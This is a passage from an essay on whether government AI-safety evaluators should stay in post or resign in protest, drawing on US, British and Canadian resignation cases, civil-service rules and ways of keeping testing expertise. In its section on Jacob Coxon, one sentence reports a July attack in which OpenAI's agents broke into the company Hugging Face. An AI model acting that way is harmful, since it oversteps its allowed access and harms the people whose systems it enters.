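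*G* also depends on what she could do outside government. According to the guide, Covid-19 turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers almost overnight. If a government in a crisis would rehire an evaluator, or consult her wherever she worked, being in her post when policy changed would be worth less.

### What the model leaves out

The model does not rule out any action. If *G* were large enough, it would favour falsifying a report to stay in post, so she should use the model only to compare options within her limits.

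The model also assumes that she does no more good after losing her post. If she could still do outside work worth 0.5, staying would be worth 1.02 when *q* is 0.05, making it the better option. In this example, staying comes out ahead if outside work after a dismissal is worth more than about 0.24. But being fired may make her harder to employ. Practice Source's *A Survival Guide for Justice Department Attorneys* warns that the way lawyers leave can matter a great deal to their later job prospects.

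The value of leaving can fall while she waits. Newland thinks a mass departure of government lawyers would have done the most good in 2017, before Trump firmly controlled his party. If a year's delay cut the chance of winning the reform from 3% to 1%, leaving would be worth only 0.6. Wittes, however, advised waiting for an illegal order. Both may be right, because an illegal order gives the public something definite to object to, but by the time it comes the president may have less to fear from objections.

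Her colleagues' choices matter too. If resigning with a group let her raise the chance of reform by seven percentage points instead of three, leaving would be worth 1.2, slightly more than staying in the first example. But if several colleagues had already left, the unit might need her more, which would raise *f*.

The greatest weakness is that she supplies the numbers herself. An evaluator who loves her job can put *q* at 12% and stay, while one with a good offer from an AI company can put it at 8% and go, and no evidence available to either could show which estimate was right. Her confidant could help by estimating *q* and *f* before seeing her figures. If their estimates favor different options, she should treat the decision as close and choose an early date to review it.

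## Resigning quietly, publicly or as a group

An evaluator's resignation will influence outsiders only if they learn why she left and have some reason to believe her.

### Why cost makes a resignation credible

People leave government for higher pay, a shorter commute or a new baby, so a departure alone is weak evidence of trouble. Suppose one testing unit in ten is hiding a dangerous result, and 18% of staff in those units leave quietly each year, compared with 15% elsewhere. An outsider who hears only that someone has left a unit should raise their estimate of the chance that the unit is hiding such a result from 10% to about 12%.

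Resignations in protest are rarer and more informative. If 5% of staff resign in protest each year in units that hide results, and 0.5% elsewhere, a protest raises the chance that a unit is hiding results to 53%. The 0.5% is low because few people would give up a salary and a career over an ordinary disagreement. If they could protest without giving up either, perhaps 3% of staff in units that don't hide results would do it, and a protest would raise the chance to only 16%.

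Giving up a job is evidence that an official is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, so outsiders also need some reason to think she knows the subject. Samuel Hart, a retired US ambassador, set a high standard in a letter to The Foreign Service Journal, *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (2013). He thought resignations had little effect unless the official was at least an ambassador or just below cabinet rank, had special knowledge, and got effective publicity. He could think of only two recent examples, Elliot Richardson in 1973 and Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state who resigned in 1980 over the military mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. Vance did not stop the mission, so even an official who meets Hart's standard may change nothing.

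Naming the specific event that prompted a resignation helps because other people can check it. "My director removed a test result on 4 March" can lead to an inquiry, while people will mostly just argue about "the agency has lost its way". The official also has to give the reason personally. In November 1967 Charles Frankel, who ran educational and cultural affairs at the State Department, wrote in his resignation letter only that he wanted to return to private life. His associates told reporters that he was dismayed by the Vietnam War but had left mainly because Congress would not pay for educational attachés abroad, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Official Resigns in Dismay*. His resignation therefore gave opponents of the war little they could use. Similarly, Chris Fall left the US AI testing centre in July 2026 with no public explanation, as Collins (2026) reported in *Trump's head of AI safety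 agency just resigned*, so outsiders could only guess at his reasons.

### What protest did to careers

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied senior officials who resigned in the United States and Britain during the twentieth century. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official made "reasonably loud, clear" criticism under his own name between six months before leaving and two years after. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, gives their main figures.

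| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigners who protested in public | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who did so | 20% | 41.7% |

Of the American officials who resigned in protest, 11.8% returned to government in any post, compared with 35.8% of those who left quietly. Time's review of the book *Resignation in Protest* likened departing American officials to guests too polite to admit that the party was bad.

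These percentages come from small numbers. The American figures are consistent with 34 protesters, one of whom regained his rank. At the quiet resigners' rate, about seven would have, so the American gap is probably not due to chance. The British figures are consistent with 42 protesters and 36 quiet resigners, and if two more quiet resigners had returned to high office, the protesters' advantage would have disappeared. The British resigners were also mostly ministers, who kept their seats in Parliament when they left.

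Shapiro doubted that the figures could show how much protesting hurts an official's chances of returning to government. A protester might stay out because his party lost power, or because he no longer wanted to serve. The definition also leaves out some effective opponents. Thomas Jefferson left George Washington's cabinet quietly in 1793, but he had already helped found an opposition party behind the scenes, and he later won the presidency as its leader.

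Weisband and Franck believed that a protest resignation improves public debate even if the policy stays the same or the protester is wrong about it. Shapiro replied that someone who has resigned publicly wants vindication, and may select the facts that support their case. If the other facts are secret, the president can't answer properly and will be tempted to attack the official instead. Shapiro preferred the example of Dean Acheson, who quietly left Franklin Roosevelt's Treasury in 1933 over economic policy. Acheson thought the voters had chosen Roosevelt to decide such things, and let him answer to them at the next election. His example is a good model for an evaluator who resigns over a lawful policy, but a poor one if she has seen her superiors hide a danger.

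### Who resigned under Trump, and why

Kathleen Clark identified 142 officials who resigned during the first Trump administration and gave some sign that they were doing so over something Trump or his administration had said or done. Of these, 55 had full-time jobs, including 21 civil servants and 27 people Trump's own administration had appointed. The other 87 had part-time roles, mostly on advisory boards.

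Clark sorted the reasons they gave into three groups. Some refused to take part in a particular act. David Rank, the senior American diplomat in Beijing, resigned after 27 years' service rather than deliver formal notice that the United States was leaving the Paris climate agreement. A spokesman for the immigration enforcement agency told his superiors that their public statements were wrong, and quit after they asked him to deflect questions.

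Other officials wanted to distance themselves from policies they had no part in. Clark thinks most of the resignations were for this reason, including dozens after Trump's remarks about the 2017 white supremacist rally in Charlottesville. A third group had concluded that staying was futile. Ten of the 12 members of a national parks advisory board left in January 2018 because the Interior Department would not meet them.

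Many of these resignations required little sacrifice. A chief executive gives up very little by leaving an unpaid council and may please customers by doing it. Uber's chief executive left one council after 200,000 customers deleted the company's app. The 23 Trump appointees who resigned over the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 had about two weeks left in their jobs. Rank and the immigration spokesman gave up much more, and each could describe an act that he had refused to carry out or defend.

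Clark counted resignations and the reasons for them, but did not measure their results. She thinks the number under Trump was unusually high, but knows of no similar list for earlier presidents. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a campaign group, counted 72 protest resignations in the first eight months of Trump's second term, according to Common Dreams. The two counts may use different definitions, so comparing them can't show whether officials had become more willing to resign.

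### Bosnia, Gaza and the Adams case

George Kenney, who worked on Yugoslavia at the State Department, resigned publicly in August 1992 because he thought the government was doing too little to stop the killing in Bosnia. Marshall Harris, Jon Western and Stephen Walker followed a year later. The Intercept (2017) contrasts their public resignations with the quiet ones of Anthony Lake and three other aides, who left Henry Kissinger's staff in 1970 over the invasion of Cambodia and did not make their reasons public.

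The Bosnia resignations drew attention, and some of the four officials kept campaigning from outside government. But NATO did not begin sustained bombing until August 1995, three years after Kenney left and a few weeks after the massacre at Srebrenica. The department could easily replace junior officers, and their successors had no more control over the policy. Lake, by then President Clinton's national security adviser, drew up the American plan for ending the war. He had kept his chance of high office by leaving quietly 25 years earlier, though his silence had not helped Cambodia.

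The resignations over Gaza began on 18 October 2023, when Josh Paul left the State Department bureau that handles arms transfers. He wrote in a public letter that he had stayed through earlier disputes because he thought he was doing more good than harm, but no longer believed this. By the next July, at least a dozen officials from several agencies had also resigned. Stacy Gilbert, a long-serving refugee specialist, had perhaps the clearest trigger. She had worked on a report to Congress about Israel's use of American weapons, and she resigned in May 2024 because the final version found that Israel was not blocking aid. She said the department's own experts knew this was false, but the department stood by the report.

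President Biden held back one shipment of heavy bombs that May because Israel was about to attack the city of Rafah, but most other weapons continued to arrive. Trump released the bombs within days of taking office in 2025. The officials had left one at a time over nine months, so the Biden administration never had to explain a sudden gap in its staff. Gilbert gave legislators a specific claim to investigate, but no committee with the power to demand the drafts used that claim to change the policy.

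The February 2025 resignations at the Justice Department had more effect. The department ordered federal prosecutors in Manhattan to drop corruption charges against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York, partly so that he could help with immigration enforcement. Danielle Sassoon, their acting head, wrote to the attorney general that Adams's lawyers had in effect offered his help in return for a dismissal. The lawyers denied this. Sassoon then resigned. Hagan Scotten, a prosecutor on the case, and five senior officials in the department's public corruption section also left, as Above the Law recounts.

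Sassoon and Scotten had both worked for conservative Supreme Court justices, so the administration could not easily dismiss them as Democrats. But Scotten had predicted in his letter that the department would eventually find somebody to sign the motion, adding, "But it was never going to be me." Within a day, officials had told the remaining corruption lawyers to choose a signer, and a veteran prosecutor had agreed to sign, reportedly to save his colleagues from being fired.

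The department wanted the judge, Dale Ho, to dismiss the charges in a way that let it bring them back later. In April he dismissed them permanently, because the threat of renewed charges would have given the mayor a reason to keep the administration happy. By then the prosecutors' letters had made the alleged bargain public. The resignations did not save the prosecution, but they probably made it harder for the administration to keep its leverage over Adams. They worked as well as they did because a judge still had to approve the motion, whereas most decisions on Bosnia or Gaza needed no approval from outside the executive branch.

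### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 with a series of posts accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His main post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*.

He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because they vest after six. He had also spent three years training models at the two companies. But he was fairly junior, and he told an interviewer that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He warned about what competition might lead companies to do, so outsiders had no particular act to investigate.

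Support from someone more senior partly made up for this. Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that the posts gained attention after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Hubinger putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at ">10%", but Scripps News reported it as under 10%, probably because someone misread the symbol. A public letter or post needs to be simple enough that misreporting like this doesn't change its message.

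Critics also questioned Coxon's motives. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Coxon had lost his shares and had no stake in Anthropic's value, which counts somewhat against this. An official who resigns can expect the same accusation, and would do well to disclose her next job and any financial interests before anyone asks.

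The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that after the resignation Trump made "a series of policy changes", including a new Super Intelligence Force to oversee AI policy. The timing alone doesn't show that the resignation caused these changes, and The Week's *AI* was already describing the White House's turn back towards oversight in May. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, senior officials met almost daily in the months after a May dispute over an executive order. They were worried about Anthropic's Mythos model and the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. The account does not mention Coxon, but it appeared in mid-September, before Trump made most of the later changes, so it can't rule out that Coxon influenced them.

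Coxon may have had an indirect effect. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace within days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), and later that month Trump invited industry leaders to Washington. But the chief executives had other reasons to speak up. Nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for regulation, and OpenAI's chief scientist had given a similar warning two days before Coxon left.

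Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, but Trump said the following Monday that the only regulation America needed was a strong and smart president. The accord that the companies signed at the end of September was voluntary and 308 words long. Coxon probably influenced when the argument about AI started and how many people heard it, but there is little evidence that he changed what the government did.

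### Alone or together

An official who resigns alone can choose her timing and say what she means, but her superiors can call her an eccentric and fill her post. A group is harder to dismiss, because critics would have to claim that every member had the same grudge or made the same mistake. The chief executive of Johnson & Johnson recalled that, after Charlottesville, members of Trump's manufacturing council decided a "united withdrawal" would have the most impact.

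Group resignations fail when superiors want the group gone. Six of the 20 or so members of the presidential advisory council on HIV and AIDS resigned in June 2017, and Trump dismissed all the others six months later. Even the three CDC leaders who left together in August 2025 did not change the health secretary's course. If five evaluators leave a small testing unit that a hostile director has started to dismantle, they may help the director finish dismantling it.

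Threatening to resign together can achieve more than resigning, as it did at the Justice Department in January 2021. The threat works only if superiors need most of the group. In the Adams case, superiors needed only one signature, and they got it by threatening the people who remained. Evaluators are in a stronger position if the director needs a whole team to run a test than if he needs only one of them to sign a report.

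The members also have to trust one another. If three of five back out, the other two lose their jobs and the director learns how weak the opposition is. Each member could give a signed resignation letter to a lawyer, who would release the letters only after receiving at least four. They should intend to leave for good, because federal employees may not strike, and an agency could treat temporary resignations as a strike.

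There is also a democratic objection to using such a threat over policy. *On Resignation*, an article in the journal Armed Forces & Society, argues that the most senior military officers should not resign in protest at all, because doing so would draw them into politics, weaken civilian control and probably fail. The argument is strongest for generals, because they command armed forces, but it has some force for any official with skills the government can't replace. A group that threatens to leave over an unlawful order is defending the law, but if it uses the threat to keep a testing programme that elected leaders want to cut, it is trying to override their decision by pressure. Its members may still leave and explain why.

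### When to go, and how to explain it

Benjamin Wittes advised officials to wait for an illegal order, but an official who waits until a policy is in force may be too late to stop it. Resigning earlier does not always help either. Three American diplomats resigned in the weeks before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, when the evidence about the war was still in dispute and the troops were already in place. Hart thought Colin Powell, the secretary of state, might have stopped the war by resigning, which is possible, but Powell stayed in office.

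A well-timed resignation can do little against a clear public choice. Alexandra Hall Hall resigned as Brexit counsellor at the British embassy in Washington on 3 December 2019, as she recalls in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Hall Hall, 2021). Nine days later, voters gave a large majority to the government whose Brexit policy she had been explaining.

The best time to resign is usually after superiors have committed to a specific act and before someone else decides whether to approve it. Sassoon resigned before the judge ruled. An evaluator who objects to a false safety finding could resign before a committee votes on a bill that relies on it.

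A resignation letter lets an official choose her words and publish them while people are paying attention. It should state what happened, when, and how she knows, and say what she is leaving out for legal reasons. But readers can't question her, and the letter may sound like a complaint from someone who lost an argument. Testimony to Congress is slower, and she has less control over it. Members can cross-examine her, demand the records she had to leave behind, and compare her account with those of her former colleagues. Lying under oath is a crime, which gives people another reason to believe her. Testimony fails if no committee chair wants to hear it, or if members of both parties use the hearing only to make speeches.

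### Duties after leaving

Resigning frees an official from her superiors' orders but not from most of her duties of secrecy. The main American rules are these.

| Rule | What it restricts | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Disclosing it to anyone without clearance and a need to know, for life | Criticising policy without revealing secrets |
| Prepublication review | Publishing work on certain subjects before the government has checked it for secrets | Publishing after approval, or challenging a refusal in court |
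| Developers' trade secrets | Revealing them to the press or a new employer | Reporting a suspected crime in confidence to a government official or a lawyer |
| Post-employment law | Representing a new employer to the government on a specific matter she worked on | Most other work for that employer, and testimony under oath |

Prepublication review mainly binds people who have worked for intelligence agencies or had access to the most sensitive material. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. The standard agreement for the most sensitive access gives the government up to 30 working days to respond. An evaluator bound by such an agreement could lose public attention while she waits for permission to explain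 herself, so she should find out before she resigns whether it covers her resignation letter.

An official who resigns also gives up legal rights. If her agency fires her for refusing an order, she may be able to appeal, but to appeal a resignation she usually has to prove that the agency forced her out. If her post still allows an appeal to a body outside the agency, this is another reason to refuse an order in writing before resigning over it, although her superiors may move her to other work instead of firing her.

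An official's resignation also burdens her colleagues. They inherit her unfinished tests, and managers may suspect them of sharing her views. She can help by documenting her work and telling them in advance that she is leaving, unless knowing in advance would make them look like accomplices. She should not speak for them in her resignation letter without their consent.

An evaluator's most likely employers are the companies whose models she has tested. While still in government, she must stop working on matters that affect a company as soon as she begins talking to it about a job. If she resigns in protest and immediately joins a developer, people will wonder how much she sacrificed. Joining a research group or university would raise fewer doubts but probably pay less.

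## Resignation by senior officials in Westminster systems

British civil servants face stricter limits on public comment than American ones, both in office and after they leave. In Westminster systems (parliamentary governments modelled on Britain's), permanent, politically impartial officials advise ministers frankly in private. Ministers then decide, and answer to Parliament for the decision. By convention, an official who cannot carry out a lawful decision resigns and does not campaign against it.

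The modern version of this rule followed a leak by Clive Ponting, a defence ministry official who in 1984 sent an MP documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship in the Falklands War. In February 1985 a jury acquitted him of breaking the Official Secrets Act. Two weeks later Robert Armstrong, the head of the civil service, wrote in a note that the service had no constitutional identity separate from the government of the day. Under the note, an official with a fundamental objection could raise it with his superiors. If they did not satisfy him, he had to obey or resign, and in either case keep quiet.

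*The Civil Service code* (2015), which forms part of every civil servant's contract, requires officials to serve any government to the best of their ability, in a way that would let a future government trust them too. They may not frustrate a policy once ministers have decided on it, speak to the media without a minister's authorisation, or disclose official information without authority, even after leaving. They also may not knowingly mislead ministers, Parliament or anyone else. An official who has used the complaints procedure and still feels unable to carry out an instruction "will have to resign".

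### Steps short of resignation

An official who objects to an instruction normally starts by putting her advice in writing. The Code forbids her to leave out inconvenient facts, so a minister cannot properly complain if she includes them. The advice stays on file for auditors and inquiries, although the public may not see it for years.

An official who thinks she has been told to break the Civil Service Code can complain to her manager or to a nominated officer in her department, and then to the independent Civil Service Commission. The Commission has the final say on whether anyone broke the Code, but it can only publish its findings and make recommendations, according to *Civil Service Code*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London research group. Markson (2024) reported in *Just 2.5% of civil service code appeals made last year were valid* that 117 of the 120 complaints the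 Commission received in a year fell outside its remit, which suggests that many officials misunderstand what the procedure is for.

An official who thinks a lawful policy is reckless has no grounds for complaint under the Code. She can ask to move to other work, and a sensible manager may agree. But the Code does not entitle her to a transfer, and a specialist may have no other team to join.

The most senior officials can also demand a written order, though only over spending. A department's permanent secretary, its top official, is usually also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for its use of public money. If a minister wants to go ahead with a plan that fails any of four tests, the accounting officer should ask for a ministerial direction. The tests are:

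- regularity, meaning that the spending has a legal basis and the approval of Parliament and the Treasury;
- propriety, meaning that the plan meets high standards of public conduct and Parliament's rules on spending;
- value for money, compared with the alternatives, including doing nothing;
- feasibility, meaning that the department can carry out the plan accurately, sustainably and on time.

A direction makes the minister responsible for the decision, and the official then carries it out. According to the government's collection, *Ministerial Directions*, ministers have been expected to publish directions since 2011 unless the matter must stay confidential. None appeared between 2011 and 2014, but the collection has entries for every year since 2018. The Institute for Government (2021) counted 19 in 2020, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. Many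 concerned emergency spending during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The true number may be higher because directions can be confidential. Accounting officers show these to the chairs of two parliamentary committees, according to a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. When an MP asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, Murray (2026) replied for the Treasury in *Ministerial Powers* that it did not publish this information.

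Some directions don't involve a disagreement. In April 2025 the business department's permanent secretary supported a plan to keep British Steel's blast furnaces running, but had no time to assess it against the four tests. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, therefore directed him to proceed with it.

In other cases the official had real doubts. In 2018 the education department's permanent secretary warned that preparations for T-levels, a new technical qualification, were rushed, but added that it was "perfectly proper" for the minister to weigh other considerations. An independent guide, also called *Ministerial Directions*, records that only 1,029 students took the qualification when it began in 2020, and that several later subjects were delayed. In 2022 the Home Office's permanent secretary, Matthew Rycroft, said he lacked evidence that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter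 enough people to be worth the cost. Priti Patel, the home secretary, directed him to proceed. By the time the next government cancelled the scheme in 2024, Britain had spent about £700 million on it and only four people, all volunteers, had gone. Both officials put their doubts on the public record and kept their jobs, but neither stopped the policy.

### Elizabeth Wilmshurst and the Iraq war

Ministerial directions were little use to government lawyers who thought a war was illegal. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the Foreign Office's deputy legal adviser, resigned on 18 March 2003, two days before the invasion of Iraq. She wrote to her superior, Michael Wood, that she could not agree it was lawful to use force without a second UN Security Council resolution, and she called such a war a "crime of aggression" (*Wilmshurst Resignation Letter*, published 2005).

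Wood had reached the same legal conclusion. He had written to the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, that January to say so, and Straw had replied that he did not accept the advice. But the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had the final say on the government's legal position, and when he decided that existing resolutions were enough, Wood accepted his ruling and stayed. A BBC article, *Profile* (2010), describes Wilmshurst as the only civil servant to resign in protest at the decision to go to war.

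The House of Commons approved the war on the day she resigned, and most MPs did not know that the Foreign Office's lawyers thought it unlawful. Her letter stayed secret for two years. The government at first refused freedom of information requests for it, then released most of it in March 2005. Ministers called her resignation "honourable" and said it had complied with the Code (Lords Hansard, 2005).

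They had withheld one paragraph, which soon came out. According to The Independent, it showed that Goldsmith had changed his mind shortly before the war. Bindman, in *Tony Blair and the Iraq war*, thought the letter had increased the pressure on the government to publish Goldsmith's full advice. The government published it that April, after part of it leaked. Wilmshurst's resignation did not stop the war, but her letter helped the public learn how the government had justified it. If Wood and his team had resigned with her, and said why before the vote, MPs would at least have had to consider their view.

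### Jonathan Jones and the Internal Market Bill

Jonathan Jones, the head of the Government Legal Department and the government's most senior legal official, resigned on 8 September 2020, the day before ministers published the Internal Market Bill. The bill would have let ministers override parts of the Brexit withdrawal agreement they had signed less than a year earlier. Brandon Lewis, the Northern Ireland secretary, told the Commons that the bill would break international law in a limited way.

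Jones thanked his colleagues and declined to give a reason for resigning, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Head of Government Legal Department stands down amid reports of unhappiness*. The Financial Times had already reported that he was unhappy about the bill, so he could keep to the convention and people would still know why he had left.

The officials who stayed had a duty under the Code to comply with the law, but they could not decide for themselves what it required. The cabinet secretary, Mark Sedwill, told them working on the bill would not breach the Code. The Institute for Government explains that he could say this because ministers, through the government's law officers, had judged the bill lawful. In *Crossing the line*, Thomas described officials seriously asking one another what would make them resign. He called the Code "a compass not a map" and thought only Parliament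 could constrain ministers.

In November, the House of Lords voted by a large majority to remove the disputed clauses. The EU had also begun legal action, and ministers dropped the clauses in December after further talks with it. Jones's resignation gave the bill's opponents a useful argument, but the Lords also had votes and the EU had a treaty to negotiate. After leaving, Jones openly called the government's approach "completely bonkers", according to Civil Service World's *'The damage is done'*.

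### The Foreign Office dispute over Gaza

On 16 May 2025 more than 300 Foreign Office staff wrote to David Lammy, the foreign secretary, about Britain's "potential complicity" in Israel's conduct in Gaza. They objected in particular to continued arms sales. The department's two most senior officials, Oliver Robbins and Nick Dyer, replied on 29 May, according to Personnel Today.

Robbins and Dyer welcomed "healthy challenge" and mentioned other ways for uncomfortable staff to raise concerns (Brown, 2025, *Foreign Office Bosses Have a Suggestion for Staff With Gaza Conscience*). But they also told anyone whose disagreement was profound that "your ultimate recourse is to resign from the Civil Service" (BBC, *Foreign Office staff told to consider resigning if they disagree over Gaza*). They said the Civil Service's central bargain is that staff deliver the government's policies wholeheartedly,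 within the law and the Civil Service Code.

This accurately stated the convention and would have been a good answer to people who merely disliked the policy, but the staff were questioning whether it was legal. Morning Star's *PCS demands Cabinet Office meeting after staff told to resign over Gaza* (2025) reported that the largest civil service union feared officials could be criminally liable. The government said it had rigorously applied international law. A month later the High Court dismissed a challenge to Britain's export of F-35 fighter jet parts that might reach Israel, holding that such a sensitive decision was for ministers and Parliament. No independent body would settle the legal question for the staff, and the exports continued.

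### Canada's chief statistician

Canada has a similar convention, but its law now makes it harder for ministers to give private orders to the head of its statistics agency. In 2010 Stephen Harper's government replaced the compulsory long census form with a voluntary survey. Tony Clement, the responsible minister, suggested that Statistics Canada was comfortable with the change. Munir Sheikh, the agency's head, resigned that July. In a short public statement, he said that he could not reveal his advice but that, as a technical matter, a voluntary survey could not replace a compulsory census.

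The government went ahead, and about 69% of households responded to the 2011 survey, compared with about 94% for the previous long form. The agency withheld results for roughly 1,100 communities because the data were too poor. A new government restored the compulsory form in 2015. Under a 2017 law, before acting on a minister's directive about a statistical programme, the chief statistician can require the minister to put it in writing and publish it. This power resembles a British ministerial direction, but it protects the quality of information as well as the use of public money.

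Sheikh's disagreement was narrower than Wilmshurst's or Jones's. He accepted that ministers could choose the survey and objected only when they appeared to claim his professional support for it. An AI evaluator could make the same distinction if a minister implied that the evaluator's tests had shown a model to be safe.

### What the convention protects and conceals

The convention is most useful when governments change. A new minister inherits officials who spent years carrying out her opponents' policies, and she can work with them partly because they did not attack either side in public. If officials campaigned whenever they lost an argument, ministers would have good reason to take advice only from people they had chosen.

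Officials' silence keeps disagreement hidden when it matters most, as it did before the Iraq vote. In return for that silence, ministers are supposed to accept public responsibility. In *The forced removals of senior civil servants*, Green argued in October 2026 that the ministers' side of this bargain had broken down. He pointed to four very senior officials who had left since 2020 after displeasing ministers. One was Robbins, whom Keir Starmer, then prime minister, sacked in 2026 over the security vetting of Peter Mandelson, the ambassador to Washington. Robbins challenged his dismissal and won a settlement that October, according to LBC's *Ex-top civil servant Olly Robbins wins 'six-figure' settlement following sacking*. Four cases don't prove that the whole system has failed, but they make silence riskier for officials, who cannot defend themselves in public.

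In *Bureaucracy and Distrust*, Yong (2026) considers what would happen if a British government set out to weaken democratic checks. In 2019 Boris Johnson and his adviser Dominic Cummings discussed ignoring a law that required Johnson to request a Brexit delay. Helen MacNamara, a senior official, warned them that the police would not protect them, because "We all work for the Queen." Johnson sent the request. But other officials had worked hard to defend his suspension of Parliament that year. Yong predicts that the civil service would eventually give in to a determined government, because its main duty is to support ministers. MacNamara's warning worked when the law was clear, but officials would find it much harder to restrain ministers who could find a lawyer to support them.

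### Changes to the rules on legal risk

Recent changes give ministers more freedom in these disputed cases. In September 2026, HM Treasury's *The Simplification and Agency of Government*, a letter to all ministers, told them they could proceed with a policy whenever there was a "tenable legal argument" for it, even if the legal risk was high. New guidance from the attorney general, Ellie Reeves, applies the same test to international law. Solicitors Journal's *Attorney General provides lawyers with new guidance* reports that the guidance still requires lawyers to give ministers a full assessment of the risk.

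The change has a reasonable aim, since cautious lawyers can block a policy that a court would have allowed. But it leaves an official like Wilmshurst with even less to rely on. In his doubtful advice of 7 March 2003, Goldsmith accepted that a reasonable case could be made for war without a second resolution, and that case would probably count as tenable.

Another reform would strengthen officials' duty to be truthful. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, as the government introduced it in September 2025, set out a duty of candour towards official inquiries and a new offence of seriously misleading the public. Yong wants the civil service to start preparing now in case it has to resist a government that is hostile to democratic checks.

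### If ministers withheld an AI finding

Suppose an evaluator at the UK AI Security Institute, the counterpart of the US testing centre, finds that a new model can help amateurs attack hospital networks. The institute is part of the government's science and technology department, and the minister in charge tells her to withhold the finding.

She should first reply in writing, setting out the result, who is at risk and what could happen if nobody warns them. She could suggest telling hospitals in confidence, or publishing the conclusion without the technical details. The minister may have a good reason for secrecy, such as giving the developer time to fix the problem. If he still refuses to publish, she would normally have to accept his decision, because withholding a finding does not by itself breach the Code.

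If the minister asks the official to draft an answer telling Parliament that the tests found nothing serious, she should refuse, because the Code forbids her to mislead Parliament. She can take the matter to her nominated officer and then to the Commission, but neither can publish her finding, and the minister may answer Parliament before the Commission reaches a view. She could also alert the permanent secretary, who could seek a ministerial direction only if the decision raised a problem with public spending. If she resigned, she could say that she had lost confidence in the department's honesty about AI risks, but she could not reveal what the tests had found.

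An evaluator who told a journalist might have some protection. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official, lost her security clearance and then her job after speaking anonymously to the BBC about the evacuation of Afghanistan. A tribunal ruled her dismissal unfair in 2025, according to Personnel Today's *Whistleblowing civil servant wins unfair dismissal case*. Stewart's lawyers believed the ruling was the first of its kind, and it does not bind other tribunals. Whistleblowing law also does not protect someone whose disclosure is a crime, which is a serious danger for an evaluator who works with security secrets.

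An American evaluator in the same position would have different options:

| Step | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the legislature | Officials normally give evidence on ministers' behalf, so an unauthorised approach is risky | The law protects many reports to Congress of serious wrongdoing or danger, with limits on classified material |
| Speaking publicly while in post | Needs a minister's authorisation to talk to the media | The First Amendment protects some speech as a private citizen |
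| Complaining to a watchdog | The Civil Service Commission, which can only recommend | An inspector general or, for most staff, the Office of Special Counsel |
| Speaking after resigning | May not disclose official information without authority | May criticise policy but not reveal classified information or trade secrets |

The biggest difference is in the legislature. From January 2027 the American evaluator can take her evidence to committees that the president's opponents control, whereas a British government normally has a majority in the Commons and on most of its committees. The British evaluator may be safer inside the department, because her job security does not depend on whether the head of government has moved her post into a category like Schedule Policy/Career. She can therefore usually put a strong objection in writing and still have her job when ministers change.

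## Preserving AI safety expertise when officials stay or leave

A government that has neglected AI testing may later want to restart it quickly, as the Trump administration did in spring 2026. How fast it can do so depends on what the former staff wrote down, where they went and whether they can return.

### What a dispersing team loses

| What the team has | What it can write down | What lives only in people |
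|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Code, tasks, scoring rules and statistics | A sense of when a result looks wrong |
| Access agreements with developers | The signed terms | Working relationships, and developers' trust that the testers will guard their secrets |
| Security clearances | Nothing a successor could use | Each person's permission to see secret material, which ends with the job |
| Classified findings | Full reports, kept on government systems | Memories that leavers may not discuss with outsiders |
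| Knowledge of past mistakes | Failed tests and their causes, if anyone recorded them | Errors that seemed too small or too embarrassing to record |

An access agreement is between an agency and a company, so it remains in force after the people who negotiated it leave. But the American agreements are voluntary, and a developer that does not know the new testers may give them less access. Replacing staff who hold security clearances is slow because each newcomer has to go through a background investigation.

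Even good records can leave out something that nobody knew was important. In the 2000s the US nuclear weapons agency needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish old warheads. It had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and nearly everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product did not work properly. They eventually discovered that the material needed an impurity that the original workers had not known about, and that modern cleaning methods removed it.

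An AI test is easier to preserve because the code records most of what happened. But an evaluator may routinely restart a test when a tool crashes and never write this down because it seems obvious. A successor who counts the crashes as failures will conclude that the model is less capable than it is.

A unit can reduce this risk by teaching each test to several people. If each evaluator has a 20% chance of leaving in a year, a test that only one person understands has a 36% chance of having nobody to run it after two years. If three people know the test, the chance that all three have left is about 5%, or 26% if the annual risk is 40%. These figures assume that people leave independently, but colleagues often leave together because they dislike the same director or follow one another to another company.

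### How many people leave after an election

The best figures on staff turnover after ordinary changes of government come from *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016). The paper uses personnel records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, a period with four presidential transitions, according to NBER's *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections*.

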